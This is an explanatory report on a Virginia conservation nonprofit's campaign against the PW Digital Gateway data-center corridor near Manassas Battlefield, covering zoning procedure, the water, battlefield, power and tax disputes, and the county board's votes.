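# The Prince William Conservation Alliance's campaign against the PW Digital Gateway data-center corridor

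## The Alliance, the Pageland Lane proposal and how the county decides land use

The PW Digital Gateway was a plan to build up to 37 data centers along Pageland Lane, beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Prince William County, Virginia. The Prince William Conservation Alliance, a small local nonprofit, opposed it from 2021, as did nearby homeowners and larger preservation groups. The Board of County Supervisors, the eight elected officials who decide land use, approved the plan in 2022 and 2023. The courts then voided the approvals that construction depended on, and on July 2, 2026 the last developer terminated the project, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

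Data centers are large buildings full of servers, the computers that store files and run websites and cloud services. The spread of AI has sharply increased demand for them, because training and running AI models takes a great deal of computing. Northern Virginia was already the center of the industry, and WTOP News' *How Virginia became the world's data center capital and how it's going* (2026) describes the Washington region as home to the world's largest concentration of data centers. The Prince William Conservation Alliance and eight partner groups set out their case on a web page, *Protecting Open Spaces, Rural Lands, and National Parks*, which does not mention AI. The groups accept data centers as part of modern industry but object to where the county puts them and how many it allows.

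### The Alliance and the Coalition

The Prince William Conservation Alliance says it was founded in 2002, and its tax record agrees, though a 2015 Potomac Local News profile, *Conservation Alliance seeks to beautify, preserve Prince William*, gives 2003. The Alliance describes its mission as promoting environmental stewardship and helping residents take part in decisions about their communities. Its work has included bird counts, native-plant gardens and an annual Bluebell Festival, as well as attending many meetings on roads, schools and rezonings.

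Kim Hosen, the founding director, ran the group for about twenty years and knew the county's procedures firsthand. She spent 12 years on the Planning Commission, the appointed body that advises the Board on land use, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William conservationist bluebell lover Kim Hosen dies* (2023). Bob Weir, by then the supervisor for Gainesville, where Pageland Lane lies, called her a confidant in *Kim Hosen leaves behind legacy in Prince William County* (Weir, 2023). Later that year he moved to reject the project.

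Hosen was handing over leadership of the Alliance as the Digital Gateway neared its first vote. The Prince William Conservation Alliance advertised for a new executive director in the summer of 2022, and Court Squires was signing letters for the group by October 2022. Hosen died in April 2023. Ashley Studholme was signing the group's letters by December 2023. Studholme trained in ecology and wildlife biology, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Ashley Studholme*. The Alliance had three directors in the two and a half years between the Board's first action on the Digital Gateway and its vote on the rezonings.

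Before the Digital Gateway campaign, the Alliance's best-known achievement was Merrimac Farm, 302 acres of floodplain, fields and hardwood forest in Nokesville, next to the Marine Corps base at Quantico. The Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources owns the farm, according to the Prince William Conservation Alliance's *Merrimac Farm Wildlife Management Area (WMA)*, and the Alliance was a partner that contributed some of the money. The 2015 profile mistakenly credits the Alliance with buying it. Kafka (2008), in *Merrimac Farm to open today*, put the Navy's share at $1,429,750 and the state game department's at $608,997. Another $820,773 came from a state conservation grant that the Alliance won. The negotiations took at least five years.

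The Prince William Conservation Alliance's *Annual Report 2015-16* describes two smaller fights that somewhat resemble the later one. When the state transportation department tried to move a planned commuter parking lot onto a working farm, the Alliance got residents to send more than 200 letters and brought the Board's chairman to its press conference. The state dropped the site. When the county school system applied to build on a wooded park, nearly 75 people came to the public meeting, none of them in favor, and the school system began looking at private land next door. The Alliance wrote these accounts for its donors, but they show that it was practiced at reading applications early and getting people to attend meetings.

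The Alliance did this on very little money. The 2015 profile put its annual budget at $100,000, and the annual report for 2015-16 shows $110,700 in support, a staff of two and about a third of spending on planning issues. For the year to June 2022, Intellispect's *Prince William Conservation Alliance*, a digest of tax filings, lists revenue of $212,400. Cause IQ's *Prince William Conservation Alliance* lists $289,800 for the following year, with expenses of $254,322 and three employees. By fiscal 2024 revenue had reached $394,100, against an operating budget of about $233,000, according to Impala's *Prince William Conservation Alliance*. Revenue nearly doubled over the two years in which the Board held its main votes on the Digital Gateway. It is unclear how much of the increase the campaign brought in, and the spending also had to cover the festival, the gardens and the group's other work.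 In 2025 its funders included the charitable foundation of Dominion Energy, the electric utility whose power lines for data centers the Alliance's allies had fought.

Those allies included the Coalition to Protect Prince William County (the Coalition), which is easy to confuse with the Alliance. The Coalition grew out of residents' opposition to a power line and substation that Dominion proposed in 2014 to serve one customer, an Amazon data center in Haymarket. The line's towers would have been more than 100 feet tall. The Coalition's *Coalition to Protect PWC (Prince William County)* describes it as a volunteer group with no paid directors. The Coalition's 501(c)(4) tax status allows more lobbying than the Alliance's 501(c)(3) charitable status.

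Pawloski's *Virginia groups oppose proposed mega-data center* reports that Elena Schlossberg, the Coalition's founder and president, joined the Alliance's board before she founded the Coalition and became interested in land use there. The Alliance's 2015-16 report lists her as a director, at least a year after the Coalition began, and its website still listed her in late 2025. The Coalition joined a friend-of-the-court brief against the rezonings in the Virginia Court of Appeals, but the Alliance did not.

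### The overlay district and the Rural Crescent

The Haymarket dispute also led the county to change its zoning. The Board adopted the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District (the overlay district) on May 17, 2016 (Prince William County, 2026). An overlay adds rules to a piece of land's existing zoning. This one was meant to steer data centers toward places with enough electric power, so that utilities would not have to run new lines through neighborhoods and farmland. Inside it, developers could build some data centers "by right", meaning without a Board vote. The Alliance and its partners put the original district at about 8,700 acres, while Prince William County's *Data Center Overlay Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) gives about 9,500.

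The district encouraged data centers in certain places but did not prohibit them elsewhere. According to a draft ordinance from Prince William County (2022), the overlay was never meant to be the only area for data centers. Developers with land outside it could still ask the Board for permission, and many did. The Prince William Conservation Alliance and its partners counted a little over 5 million square feet of data centers in the county in 2021 and nearly 80 million in the pipeline a few years later, much of it outside the district. Pageland Lane was also outside the district, as Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation pointed out in comments included in All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

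Pageland Lane lay inside the Rural Crescent, an older district with nearly the opposite purpose. In 1998 the Board divided the county into a Development Area and a Rural Area, which soon became known as the Rural Crescent because of its shape on the map. The basic rule was one new house per 10 acres, with few if any public water and sewer lines, according to Potomac Local News' *What will save the Rural Crescent* (2018). Prince William County's *Rural Preservation (Rural Area Plan)* (2021) puts the Rural Area at about 117,000 acres, or 52% of the county, while the Alliance and its partners count 75,000 acres in the Crescent.

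The Alliance had defended this line for most of its existence, as much because of cost as scenery. In its 2015-16 report, it argued that houses far from jobs force the county to build roads and schools out to them, which benefits a few landowners at the expense of taxpayers everywhere. Corey Stewart, then the Board's chairman, doubted that the rule was working. He warned in 2018 that if the county did nothing, the whole area would be carved into 10-acre lots with a home on each. The Crescent later lost its formal status. On December 13, 2022, six weeks after the first Digital Gateway vote, the Board adopted a new land-use chapter and began removing references to the "Rural Area" from the county code, according to Prince William County's *Zoning Text Amendments to Implement the Land Use Chapter*.

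### Plan amendments and rezonings

Developers in effect needed two decisions from the Board to put data centers on farmland in the Rural Crescent. The first was an amendment to the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range guide to land use. In *Request to answer outstanding questions related to Prince William Digital Gateway* (Horner, 2022), Rebecca Horner, the acting planning director, explained that the plan is not binding, unlike the zoning ordinance, which has the force of law. She also addressed a question residents kept asking, which was who the applicant was. She said there wasn't one in the usual sense. Landowners may request a plan amendment, but only the Board can start one, and from then on the proposal is the Board's.

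The second decision was a rezoning, an ordinance that changes what an owner may legally build on particular parcels. Owners do have a right to apply for one. Under Prince William County's *Rezonings & Proffer Amendments*, planning staff analyze the application and make a recommendation, the Planning Commission holds a public hearing and gives its advice, and the Board holds another hearing and votes. Neither the staff nor the Commission can block a rezoning. Both recommended denying the Digital Gateway rezonings, but the Board approved them.

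Developers can improve their chances by attaching proffers, which are voluntary promises that become binding once the Board accepts them. In the Digital Gateway rezonings, for example, proffers capped noise at 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, measured at the boundary of land zoned for homes. The caps did not apply to construction or to emergency generators during a power outage.

The order of the two decisions mattered because the county expects a rezoning to be consistent with the plan, which had marked the land along Pageland Lane for farms, large estates and environmental protection. Amending the plan made a data-center rezoning consistent with it but did not permit any construction. Opponents therefore had two votes to fight. Undoing the second would not undo the first, and the plan amendment was still in place after the courts had voided the rezonings.

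### The proposal

The proposal began in late 2020, when landowners and homeowners on Pageland Lane approached members of the Board about selling their property to data center developers, according to All Virginia News. The corridor already had high-voltage transmission lines and fiber-optic cable, which the industry looks for first. The request relied on both, according to *PW Digital Gateway*, the Prince William County planning office's project page. It covered 27 parcels, totaling about 802 acres according to Horner's memo.

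The Board took up the request on July 20, 2021 and greatly expanded it, telling staff to study the entire corridor between Route 29 and Sudley Road, a total of 194 parcels and 2,139 acres. Its stated reasons were to consider traffic, land use and the environment together, to look carefully at the edges of the battlefield and of Conway Robinson State Forest, and to preserve as much of the area as possible. In April 2022, property owners in Catharpin Valley Estates, a nearby subdivision, asked the county to add their land to the corridor, and staff told them to file their own request.

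QTS, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone, and Compass Datacenters planned to build there. *Data Center Mega Campus Gets Green Light in Rural VA* (GlobeSt, 2022) put their planned campuses at 1,636 acres when the Board adopted the plan amendment in November 2022. The total acreage was somewhat higher in the three rezonings the Board approved in December 2023, according to the Court of Appeals opinion in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael, 2026). Compass applied to rezone the middle section through H&H Capital Acquisitions, and QTS applied for the land on either side through two companies named GW Acquisition.

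| Rezoning | Developer | Acres | Floor area (million sq ft) | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass | 884 | 11.5 | 85 feet on most of the site |
| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 | 7.0 | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 | 3.7 | 60 feet |
| Total | | 1,760 | 22.2 | |

That is roughly four times the data center space that the Alliance and its partners count for the whole county in 2021. Pawloski reports that the complex would have been the largest in the world, ahead of one in Inner Mongolia.

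The three rezonings cover 379 fewer acres than the plan area, although news reports often give 2,100 acres for both. The difference probably comes from how staff drew the plan boundary. They started with the original request and the corridor the Board had named, then added established communities, cultural and environmental sites, and land whose owners had expressed interest. Staff included some of that land so that planners could study it, and the developers applied to rezone only the parcels they wanted for their campuses.

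## The case for the corridor and the case against it

### What supporters hoped to gain

The main argument for the Digital Gateway was tax revenue. Prince William County relied heavily on property taxes from homes, and Ann Wheeler, who chaired the Board when it approved the project, wanted businesses to pay a larger share. In an interview that All Virginia News summarizes, she recalled that a 30% commercial tax base seemed a "moonshot" in 2019. She said the fiscal 2020 budget included about $65 million from taxes on data centers and their equipment, while the fiscal 2027 budget projects about $550 million. Projected investment in the Digital Gateway itself ranged from $5 billion to $20 billion. QTS estimated that the county would gain about $500 million a year in tax revenue, in a statement carried by FOX 5 DC's *Prince William County greenlights controversial data center project near Manassas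 Battlefield*.

In a September letter to the Planning Commission, QTS and Compass (2022) argued that data centers pay a lot of tax and use very few public services, which would leave the county more money for schools, affordable housing and mental health care. They also pointed out that high-voltage lines on 115-foot towers already cross the corridor, carrying electricity north to Loudoun County and beyond. In their view, Prince William bore the burden of these lines and got little of the benefit.

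The price attracted landowners. Beverly Davis, who owned nearly 40 acres in the corridor, told FOX 5 DC that the developers were offering him more than anyone else. The Prince William Conservation Alliance and its partners report that land prices in the county have passed $1 million an acre. At that price, 40 acres would sell for about $40 million. The Alliance considers these prices harmful because farmers and conservation groups cannot match them.

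Supporters also promised parkland. According to a post they sponsored, PW Perspective's *Support the PW Digital Gateway*, the planning staff's draft of the plan amendment called for more than 370 acres of new county parkland, 12 miles of trails and 10 more acres for the battlefield park. The draft also gave priority to research on the Thornton School, which served a community founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War. In all, 807 acres, over a third of the corridor, would be parks or protected open space. For the data centers, the companies offered the noise caps in their proffers and cooling systems that use little water.

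The parkland figures were only goals, because the plan does not bind developers. In agency comments that Prince William County collected in May 2022, the Virginia Department of Forestry asked the county to secure guaranteed acreages for new forest and conservation easements before approving the amendment. The department also warned that Conway Robinson State Forest, which the new trails would connect to, is a working forest that sometimes closes for logging and hunts, and that it gets no general state funding for trails.

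### The Alliance's case

In a 2023 letter, the Alliance and two regional groups told the Board that data centers "have a place in Prince William County", but that the land beside the battlefield was unsuitable, especially for a project this large (Butler, Bolthouse and Studholme, *PWDG falls short of the CPA and Zoning Ordinance*, 2023). The Alliance's own comments of February 2022 focused on water. Ashley Studholme, who later became its director, wrote that the proposal "goes against our commitment to protecting our water supply" (quoted in Studholme and Hosen, *From the January 20th and 27th community meetings*, 2022).

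The Alliance and 29 other organizations made a broader case in a letter to the Board on October 31, 2022, just before the vote on the plan amendment. They objected that the plan would damage the battlefield, Black and Civil War history, the reservoir and the climate, and that it would take 2,133 acres out of the Rural Crescent without adding land elsewhere.

The groups also feared the Bi-County Parkway, a highway that residents had fought for years. The draft plan called for widening Pageland Lane and studying a connection to Interstate 66, both of which were elements of the parkway. QTS and Compass asked the county to delete the study, which the groups also wanted. The companies also complained that the draft's spacing between intersections suited a 60-mph road when the plan called for 45. The county's draft motion proposed dropping the study too, but the groups expected that a wider Pageland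 Lane would revive the parkway anyway.

The groups cited a September letter from QTS and Compass as evidence that green space was a low priority for the companies. In it, the companies asked the county to remove a north-south wildlife corridor from the plan and to allow electrical equipment and drainage ponds on 15 to 20 acres marked as open space. They argued that the corridor only followed property lines, and their consultants found that animals would do better along the stream valleys. They also warned that keeping the corridor might stop Compass from going ahead. The companies may have been right about the animals, but they also had a financial reason to want the land.

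### Drinking water

The Occoquan Reservoir lies on the border between Prince William and Fairfax counties and supplies water to up to a million people. The Digital Gateway site is in its watershed, the land that drains into it. Roofs and pavement don't absorb rain the way fields and woods do, so water runs off them faster, erodes streams and carries pollutants with it. Construction also exposes soil, which rain can wash into streams as sediment.

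The 30 groups warned of up to 57,000 tons of sediment from construction, a figure they attributed to water quality engineers. This worst case assumed that proper stormwater controls were missing or poorly enforced. An earlier, preliminary analysis for the National Parks Conservation Association, an advocacy group that opposed the project, gave 28,000 to 37,000 tons, according to *Regional traffic congestion, pollution in the Occoquan?*, a page from the Piedmont Environmental Council.

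The groups also estimated that new roofs and pavement would add as much as 280 million gallons of runoff a year. *Social-ecological-technological drivers of freshwater salinization in the Occoquan Reservoir, United States* (Grant, Bhide and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that imply an average inflow to the reservoir of roughly 500 million gallons a day, so the extra runoff each year would equal about half a day's normal inflow. The more serious concerns are what the runoff would carry and how it would affect the small streams near the site.

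QTS and Compass replied that the existing land already polluted the water. They said farms there used pesticides and fertilizer, manure washed off without controls, and more than 100 homes had septic systems that could leak. The companies offered to release stormwater no faster than a forested site would, and to match a forested site's water quality. But they rejected a draft policy that encouraged developers to keep runoff on the site. They said that the ground was mostly clay and rock, and that their cooling systems needed too little water to reuse the runoff they collected.

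The cooling claim matters because some data centers use a great deal of water. American Battlefield Trust's *The Digital Invasion* gives 3 to 5 million gallons a day for a single site. QTS and Compass said they used closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same fluid, or other designs that need little or no water. They said a closed-loop building of 250,000 square feet often uses only as much water as two or three houses. At that rate the whole project would use about as much as 180 to 270 houses. Wheeler also said the buildings would be air-cooled. The Alliance and its allies objected that the final QTS proffers left room for other, unspecified technology, but the high water-use figures do not describe the design the companies proposed.

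Fairfax Water, the utility that runs the reservoir's treatment plant, took no position on data centers on Pageland Lane. In March 2022 it asked Prince William to have the Occoquan Basin Policy Board, a regional body, oversee a study of the Digital Gateway and the county's other planned land-use changes before going ahead with them. It pointed out that a computer model of the watershed already existed and that a Virginia Tech laboratory could run it, according to Bristow Beat's *Fairfax Water Addresses Development & Quality of Drinking Water from Occoquan*. The Alliance had also called for a study. The county's Sustainability Commission, whose members included Bob Weir, later the Gainesville supervisor, asked the county board to defer its vote until it had the missing information (Prince William Sustainability Commission, 2022).

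The Board heard from Fairfax Water, state regulators and Virginia Tech at a work session in June 2022, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Work Session* (2022). The Board agreed to a study but would not wait for the results, Kiser (2022) reported in *Occoquan watershed study won't delay data center decisions despite pollution concerns*. The study received funding only in February 2024, after the Board had approved both the plan amendment and the rezonings, and the researchers finished it in late 2025.

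The Alliance hosted a presentation of the results in January 2026, and a local blogger summarized it in *The Occoquan Model Run* (2026). The researchers projected that urban land would grow from about 29% to 39% of the watershed by 2040. In the most extreme scenarios, which combined that growth with heavier rain, phosphorus rose by more than 50% and ammonia by more than 60%. The researchers assumed new building in several places besides the Digital Gateway, so the study does not isolate the corridor's effect. They also assumed that construction would continue at its past rate. The model was old, left out groundwater, and got the direction of change in streamflow right only about 70% of the time. Fairfax Water's request was reasonable, but a study in 2022 with the same model probably would not have settled the argument.

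The model also left out salt, which may be the harder problem. Grant and colleagues found that sodium in the drinking water had risen over 40 years. Neither the sewage plant upstream nor the drinking water plant removes salt. Treated drinking water averages 33 milligrams of sodium per liter, above the 20 that federal health advice recommends for people on severely restricted diets. Road salt is one of the main sources. In one lightly developed part of the watershed, salinity rose modestly as hard surfaces increased from 1.9% to 3% of the land. Studholme is one of the paper's 20 authors, most of whom work at universities and water agencies. The paper supports the Alliance's view that even a little development on rural land can affect the water, although the researchers did not study data centers.

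The Alliance's preferred model was Fairfax County, which preserved 5,000 acres of parkland by the reservoir and reduced the permitted density on 41,000 more. In the Alliance's *It's all about water* (2022), Greg Prelewicz of Fairfax Water said the streams there were among the cleanest in that county. This is good evidence for limiting development in general, but it does not show how low-density housing would compare with data centers that met the forest standard the companies offered.

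### The battlefield and the cemeteries

Part of the corridor was a battlefield. The 30 groups counted more than 100 acres of "core" battlefield, the federal term for where the fighting was most direct. The Prince William County Historical Commission (2022), a county advisory body, confirmed that the federal battlefield program had mapped core land south of Little Bull Run, a stream that crosses the corridor. That whole southern area is also in a historic district on the National Register of Historic Places. The commission estimated that 5,000 to 5,500 troops were at Pageland during the Second Battle of Manassas in August 1862.

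The commission voted 10 to 1 to oppose any development in the southern area and in the northeast corner. Jennie Dean, who founded a school for Black students in Manassas, was born into slavery on a plantation in that corner. The vote did not cover the land in between, so the commission's position was narrower than that of the Alliance, which opposed the whole project.

The commission listed eight recorded cemeteries, including a "reported" mass burial from the Civil War. Its research indicated that 374 to 476 or more Confederate soldiers died of measles while camped at Pageland in 1861 and were buried there. It found no record that anyone had moved the bodies. QTS and Compass said the mass grave was undocumented and had not been located, and asked for an archaeological survey before the plan required anyone to preserve it. The deaths are much better established than the exact location of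 the graves. A survey was the obvious next step, but it could have come before a decision to put data centers there.

The two sides also disagreed about what visitors would see. The companies argued that woods would hide much of the development and that the existing towers were taller than any building they would build. They planned to keep 285 of the 525 acres in the southern district as open space, and said the park had asked them for earth banks, tree planting and studies of the view, not a complete ban on building east of the power lines. But the National Park Service firmly opposed the project, and Brandon Bies, then the park's superintendent, called it the biggest threat to the battlefield in nearly three decades. Preservation groups made their own rendering of the full project because they could not find one, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *‘Digital Gateway’ Threatens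 to Overwhelm Manassas Battlefield*.

The 30 groups cited an analysis by John W. Lyver IV that predicted noise would rise by 12.4 decibels at the Brawner Farm Interpretive Center, where the Second Battle of Manassas began, once the whole project was running. That is about 17 times as much sound energy, which most people would hear as somewhat more than twice as loud. The increase could still fall within the developers' limits, which were meant to protect homes rather than a quiet historic site. If the background level were 40 decibels, for example, it would rise to about 52, below even the nighttime cap of 55.

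Polling suggests that many people cared about the location. A May 2023 poll by the National Parks Conservation Association found that 86% of Northern Virginia residents wanted to ban data centers within a mile of national parks and historic sites, with similar support across party lines. The American Battlefield Trust cites the poll as proof that the Board had defied public opinion in November 2022, though the poll came six months after that vote. The poll also came from an opponent of the project, and a question about a general ban does not show how residents would weigh the battlefield against lower taxes.

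### Electricity

Estimates of how much electricity the project would use differ by up to a factor of two. The 30 groups gave a figure of 4 gigawatts, which they called conservative. The American Battlefield Trust gives about 3 gigawatts, and Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council put it at 3 to 6. These estimates all come from opponents of the project, but W.Media's trade press article *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026) gives a similar figure, a maximum of 5 gigawatts. Much would have depended on how densely the owners packed in servers. Spread over 22.2 million square feet, 3 to 6 gigawatts is roughly 135 to 270 watts per square foot.

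Opponents often converted these figures into numbers of homes, 1 million in the groups' letter and 750,000 on the Trust's page. Both conversions assume 4 kilowatts per home, so they are not separate evidence.

The companies' point about the existing power lines was weaker than it looked, because a site next to a line still needs spare capacity on it. Bolthouse said the project would have required several more 500-kilovolt lines, and the plans included 14 substations. Butler and colleagues complained that the companies had not shown where new lines would go. The companies and a utility representative said they normally planned routes after a final site plan, but county staff thought earlier planning was possible.

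The climate argument was partly about the county's own targets, which were to get all of its electricity from renewable sources by 2035 and to halve the region's greenhouse gas emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. The Sustainability Commission doubted that the project was compatible with either. Several gigawatts of new demand would have made both harder to meet. The effect on total emissions is less clear, because companies that cannot build in one place may build in another. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, said that limited power and local opposition were already helping to push data center investment toward Texas and the Midwest.

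### Tax revenue

Wheeler's figures show that data centers can pay for a large part of a county's budget. But the $550 million in revenue projected for fiscal 2027 includes nothing from the Digital Gateway. The county got most of the growth she wanted from data centers elsewhere in the county. If QTS's estimate was right, the Digital Gateway would have nearly doubled the projected revenue.

The estimate is hard to check, and the investment figures behind such projections vary widely. W.Media reports that the developers expected to spend about $100 billion, at least five times the amounts in Wheeler's account. The figures may differ partly because some include servers, which owners replace every few years.

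Loudoun County's experience supports the argument for a broader tax base. Its economic development director said in NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’* that the county's economy was 81% dependent on residential real estate when the housing market crashed in 2008, and that it lost a third of its tax base "almost overnight". Loudoun turned to data centers in response. The crash also shows the risk of relying too much on any one kind of property. Computer equipment loses value quickly, so a county that taxes it needs companies to keep buying more. Adding $500 million a year from the Digital Gateway would have made Prince William less dependent on homeowners but much more dependent on one industry.

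Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment. *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that staff of the legislature's audit commission found the exemption returned only 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar. This weakens the case for the state tax break but does not contradict Wheeler, because Prince William County collects its own property taxes and could benefit from a project that is a poor deal for the state.

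### Room in the overlay district

The Alliance's position depended on a better site being available. West, Eaves and colleagues, including Kim Hosen for the Alliance, asked Senator Mark Warner in a joint letter to help steer the project to a more suitable place, such as the existing overlay district. Hosen made the same argument about another proposal, next to Prince William Forest Park, saying that overlay land was available across the street (Hosen, 2022).

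The district had enough land in total, but finding 1,760 acres there for two large campuses would have been much harder than finding sites for individual buildings, because it already contained other buildings and roads and not every owner wanted to sell. The Digital Gateway rezonings allowed about 12,600 square feet of building per acre. At that density, the district's 8,700 acres would hold about 110 million square feet, more than the nearly 80 million that the Alliance and its partners later counted in the county's pipeline.

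Demand was also growing faster than the county had planned for. The Sustainability Commission noted in October 2022 that the county had exceeded in one year a consultant's 20-year high-demand forecast. The Board had begun a review in May 2021 aimed at expanding the overlay district, and Bristow Beat reported that the change could add 10,000 acres. The district probably had room for many more data centers in 2022, though likely not for the Digital Gateway as QTS and Compass designed it. Building there would have meant smaller, more scattered campuses, which was closer to what the Alliance wanted than to what the companies were offering.

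## How the Alliance campaigned and how the Board voted

### The first year

The Alliance began campaigning the day before the Board first took up the Digital Gateway. *Data Centers Here, There... in the Rural Crescent?* (2021), an alert dated July 19, asked residents to come to the next evening's meeting. The Board had not scheduled a public hearing, so the Alliance told people to speak during Citizens' Time, an open comment period at the start of the session. It wanted them to ask supervisors to keep data centers in the overlay district, where it counted about 3,100 vacant acres. Other residents objected in online comments on Prince William County's *Comprehensive Plan Amendment #CPA2021-00004, PW Digital Gateway*, and one reminded supervisors that many of them had signed a pledge to protect the Rural Crescent. The Board started the amendment anyway and more than doubled the area under study.

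The Alliance then turned to residents of Heritage Hunt, a large retirement community near the site in Gainesville. Residents said their supervisor, Pete Candland, had told them in August 2021 that the project was a "done deal" and would not affect them much. On November 4 the Alliance, the Coalition and the National Parks Conservation Association gave a briefing there on what the project involved and how to fight it. Residents responded by forming the Heritage Hunt Data Center Working Group, which studied noise, traffic and water, collected more than 1,000 signatures on a petition, and helped set up another organization that raised money for a lawyer. The briefing probably had the largest effect of any event the Alliance took part in, though the other two groups also presented and the residents did the work that followed.

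Six days later the Alliance was one of seven sponsors of "Smarter Growth and Sauvignon", an evening at a Gainesville winery that the Piedmont Environmental Council advertised to its members. In January 2022 the Alliance hosted a webinar with three of its allies. *PW Conservation Alliance Program* (2022), a blog post, summarizes the event. Jack Kooyoomjian, who had retired from the Environmental Protection Agency after 40 years, said that sediment had already taken up more than 10% of the Occoquan Reservoir, or about a billion gallons of storage. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council said that data center companies already owned most of 2,400 acres in the overlay district and were "banking" the land for later. She meant that the county had no urgent need for more data center land, but this also helps explain why a new company would look for land outside the district.

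In its *Community Report* of January 18, 2022, the Alliance told readers that the county had offered them a "false choice" between business taxes and protected land. It had also signed a letter asking the Board to postpone that month's community meetings. The county had given short notice during a COVID-19 surge, and it had no clear plan for remote participation and no draft policies for people to comment on.

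The Digital Gateway meeting went ahead on January 27, but so many people wanted to speak that the county added an online session on February 3. In a post for the Alliance, Studholme cited a count of 109 speakers over the two sessions, 70 against the project and 39 for it. Online speakers opposed it 29 to 7, so the in-person speakers must have been much more evenly split, about 41 to 32 against. Remote access, which the Alliance had pressed for, seems to have helped its side.

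The Alliance also posted other people's documents on its website, including a December 2021 letter to the Board in which the Virginia Department of Forestry (2021) analyzed the proposal. This allowed a group with two or three employees to share expert criticism with residents without much work.

### The Planning Commission and the October letter

By September 2022 the groups were trying to bring in officials from outside the county. Hosen signed the letter from West and colleagues asking Senator Mark Warner to help relocate the project. A companion letter of September 20 alerted Northern Virginia's state legislators and the Fairfax County board. On October 25 the Fairfax board voted unanimously to ask Prince William not to rezone any land in the corridor until it had studied the effect on the reservoir. The companion letter may have influenced the vote, but Fairfax Water had been asking for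 a study since March.

The Planning Commission held its hearing on September 14. The groups, including the Alliance, planned a press conference outside the building an hour beforehand, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *“PW Digital Gateway” Public Hearing on Sept. 14* (2022). More than 300 people attended the all-night hearing, the Prince William Times (2022) reported. At about 5 a.m. the commission voted 4-3 to recommend the plan amendment. Commissioner Qwendolyn Brown, who made the motion, called the project a way to fund "critical community priorities", according to Bisnow.

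Brown's motion also directed staff to include the changes QTS and Compass had requested in their letter five days earlier, such as removing the wildlife corridor. The public had not seen the letter before the hearing, and neither staff nor commissioners discussed it there.

On October 18, the Alliance and 13 other groups, including the Piedmont Environmental Council (2022), sent a letter asking the Board to return the plan to the Planning Commission. They wanted staff to present the companies' changes at a public meeting and the commission to explain which ones it was recommending. Court Squires signed for the Alliance. The request would have delayed the vote, but the Board kept its hearing date of November 1. The Board eventually adopted the staff's version of the plan, including the corridor and the buffers, so the groups got much of what they wanted in the text. It is hard to say how much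 the letter contributed, since the staff had written those protections and the Board might have kept them anyway.

The Alliance's events that month were milder than its allies'. Its newsletter *Building a better future* (2022) invited readers to Brawner Farm, on the battlefield, to hear a park historian, a descendant of the Black community known as the Settlement, and a campaigner for historic Thoroughfare. It also reported that the Board had unanimously backed a conservation easement for Dove's Landing, a 235-acre riverside park that the Alliance had worked to protect for over ten years. The Alliance still needed these supervisors' votes on other matters, which may partly explain its milder tone. The Sierra Club's *Cascade* (2022) describes a mock "Funeral for the Land" that two of the Alliance's allies, the club's Great Falls Group and the Faith Alliance for Climate Solutions, held on October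 22.

### The vote on the plan amendment

By the time of the Board's hearing, Bristow Beat's *Nearly 100 Groups Are on Record Opposing the Prince William Digital Gateway* had listed the organizations against the project. Bristow Beat is a local news site that also opposed the Planning Commission's version itself, so its coverage comes from an outlet with a position. At this stage, the county's planning staff had recommended approving the amendment, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Be there on Nov. 1* (2022).

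The hearing began at 7:30 p.m. on November 1, 2022 and ended at almost 10 the next morning. Hundreds of residents waited until after midnight to speak, and the conservation groups waited until shortly before dawn, according to the American Battlefield Trust. The Board then approved the amendment 5-2. According to the Prince William Times, Democrats Ann Wheeler, Victor Angry, Andrea Bailey, Kenny Boddye and Margaret Franklin voted yes. Republicans Jeanine Lawson and Yesli Vega voted no. Candland, the third Republican, recused himself because he had joined his neighbors in agreeing to sell his property in the corridor. His recusal left his district, Gainesville, where the project would be built, without a vote.

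The motion came from Angry, who wanted to raise the commercial tax base and said he might be out of office before the money arrived. Wheeler cited $36 billion in investment and asked why people would not work together on it. She had faced criticism for having held stock in Blackstone, QTS's owner, but said the local prosecutor had found no conflict of interest, according to the Royal Examiner's *Prince William approves Digital Gateway plan to meet rising data center demand*. Franklin added protections for historic graves. Lawson called the plan "fool's gold" and said there was still room in the overlay district. Vega said the plan's promises had "no teeth" and that the county should finish its studies first.

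Of the plan's supporters, Boddye expressed the most reservations. He would have preferred village-style housing and tourism, but thought residents would not accept them. He considered the plan's protections real because the county could recommend denying any rezoning that did not meet them, according to Bristow Beat's *Prince William Board of Supervisors Approves Digital Gateway Comp Plan Amendment*. Other supporters also promised to scrutinize individual projects, according to WTVR. The Alliance used this argument against the Board a year later.

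### The supporters' campaign and the charge of self-interest

The landowners and companies also campaigned. Vega said the landowners had a sophisticated marketing effort behind them, and it included the sponsored post about parks and trails. Their speakers talked mainly about crowded schools, underpaid teachers, and police and fire services. Vega said she had never seen so many people care about the police and schools "until this little issue came up".

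Supporters also called the opponents "special interest groups" and accused them of attacking officials personally. They pointed to a petition to recall Wheeler and to cartoons, which came from the Coalition, not the Alliance. One cartoon showed supervisors as puppets on strings, and Boddye, who is Black, called it racist. Lawson answered that an earlier cartoon had shown only Wheeler and Candland, who are white, and that the activists were not making money from their work.

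The more serious accusation was that opponents were protecting their own neighborhoods at the expense of everyone else. The supervisors in favor mostly represented the more populous east of the county, while the project was planned for the west. At the December 2023 hearing, Beverly Parsons, whose family had owned land in the corridor since 1876, called the opponents "arrogant", DCist reported. She resented the Piedmont Environmental Council and Heritage Hunt residents telling her family what to do with its land. Wheeler said that about 100 "obsessive" people had controlled the story, and complained that retirees in Heritage Hunt wrote opinion pieces but would not work with the companies.

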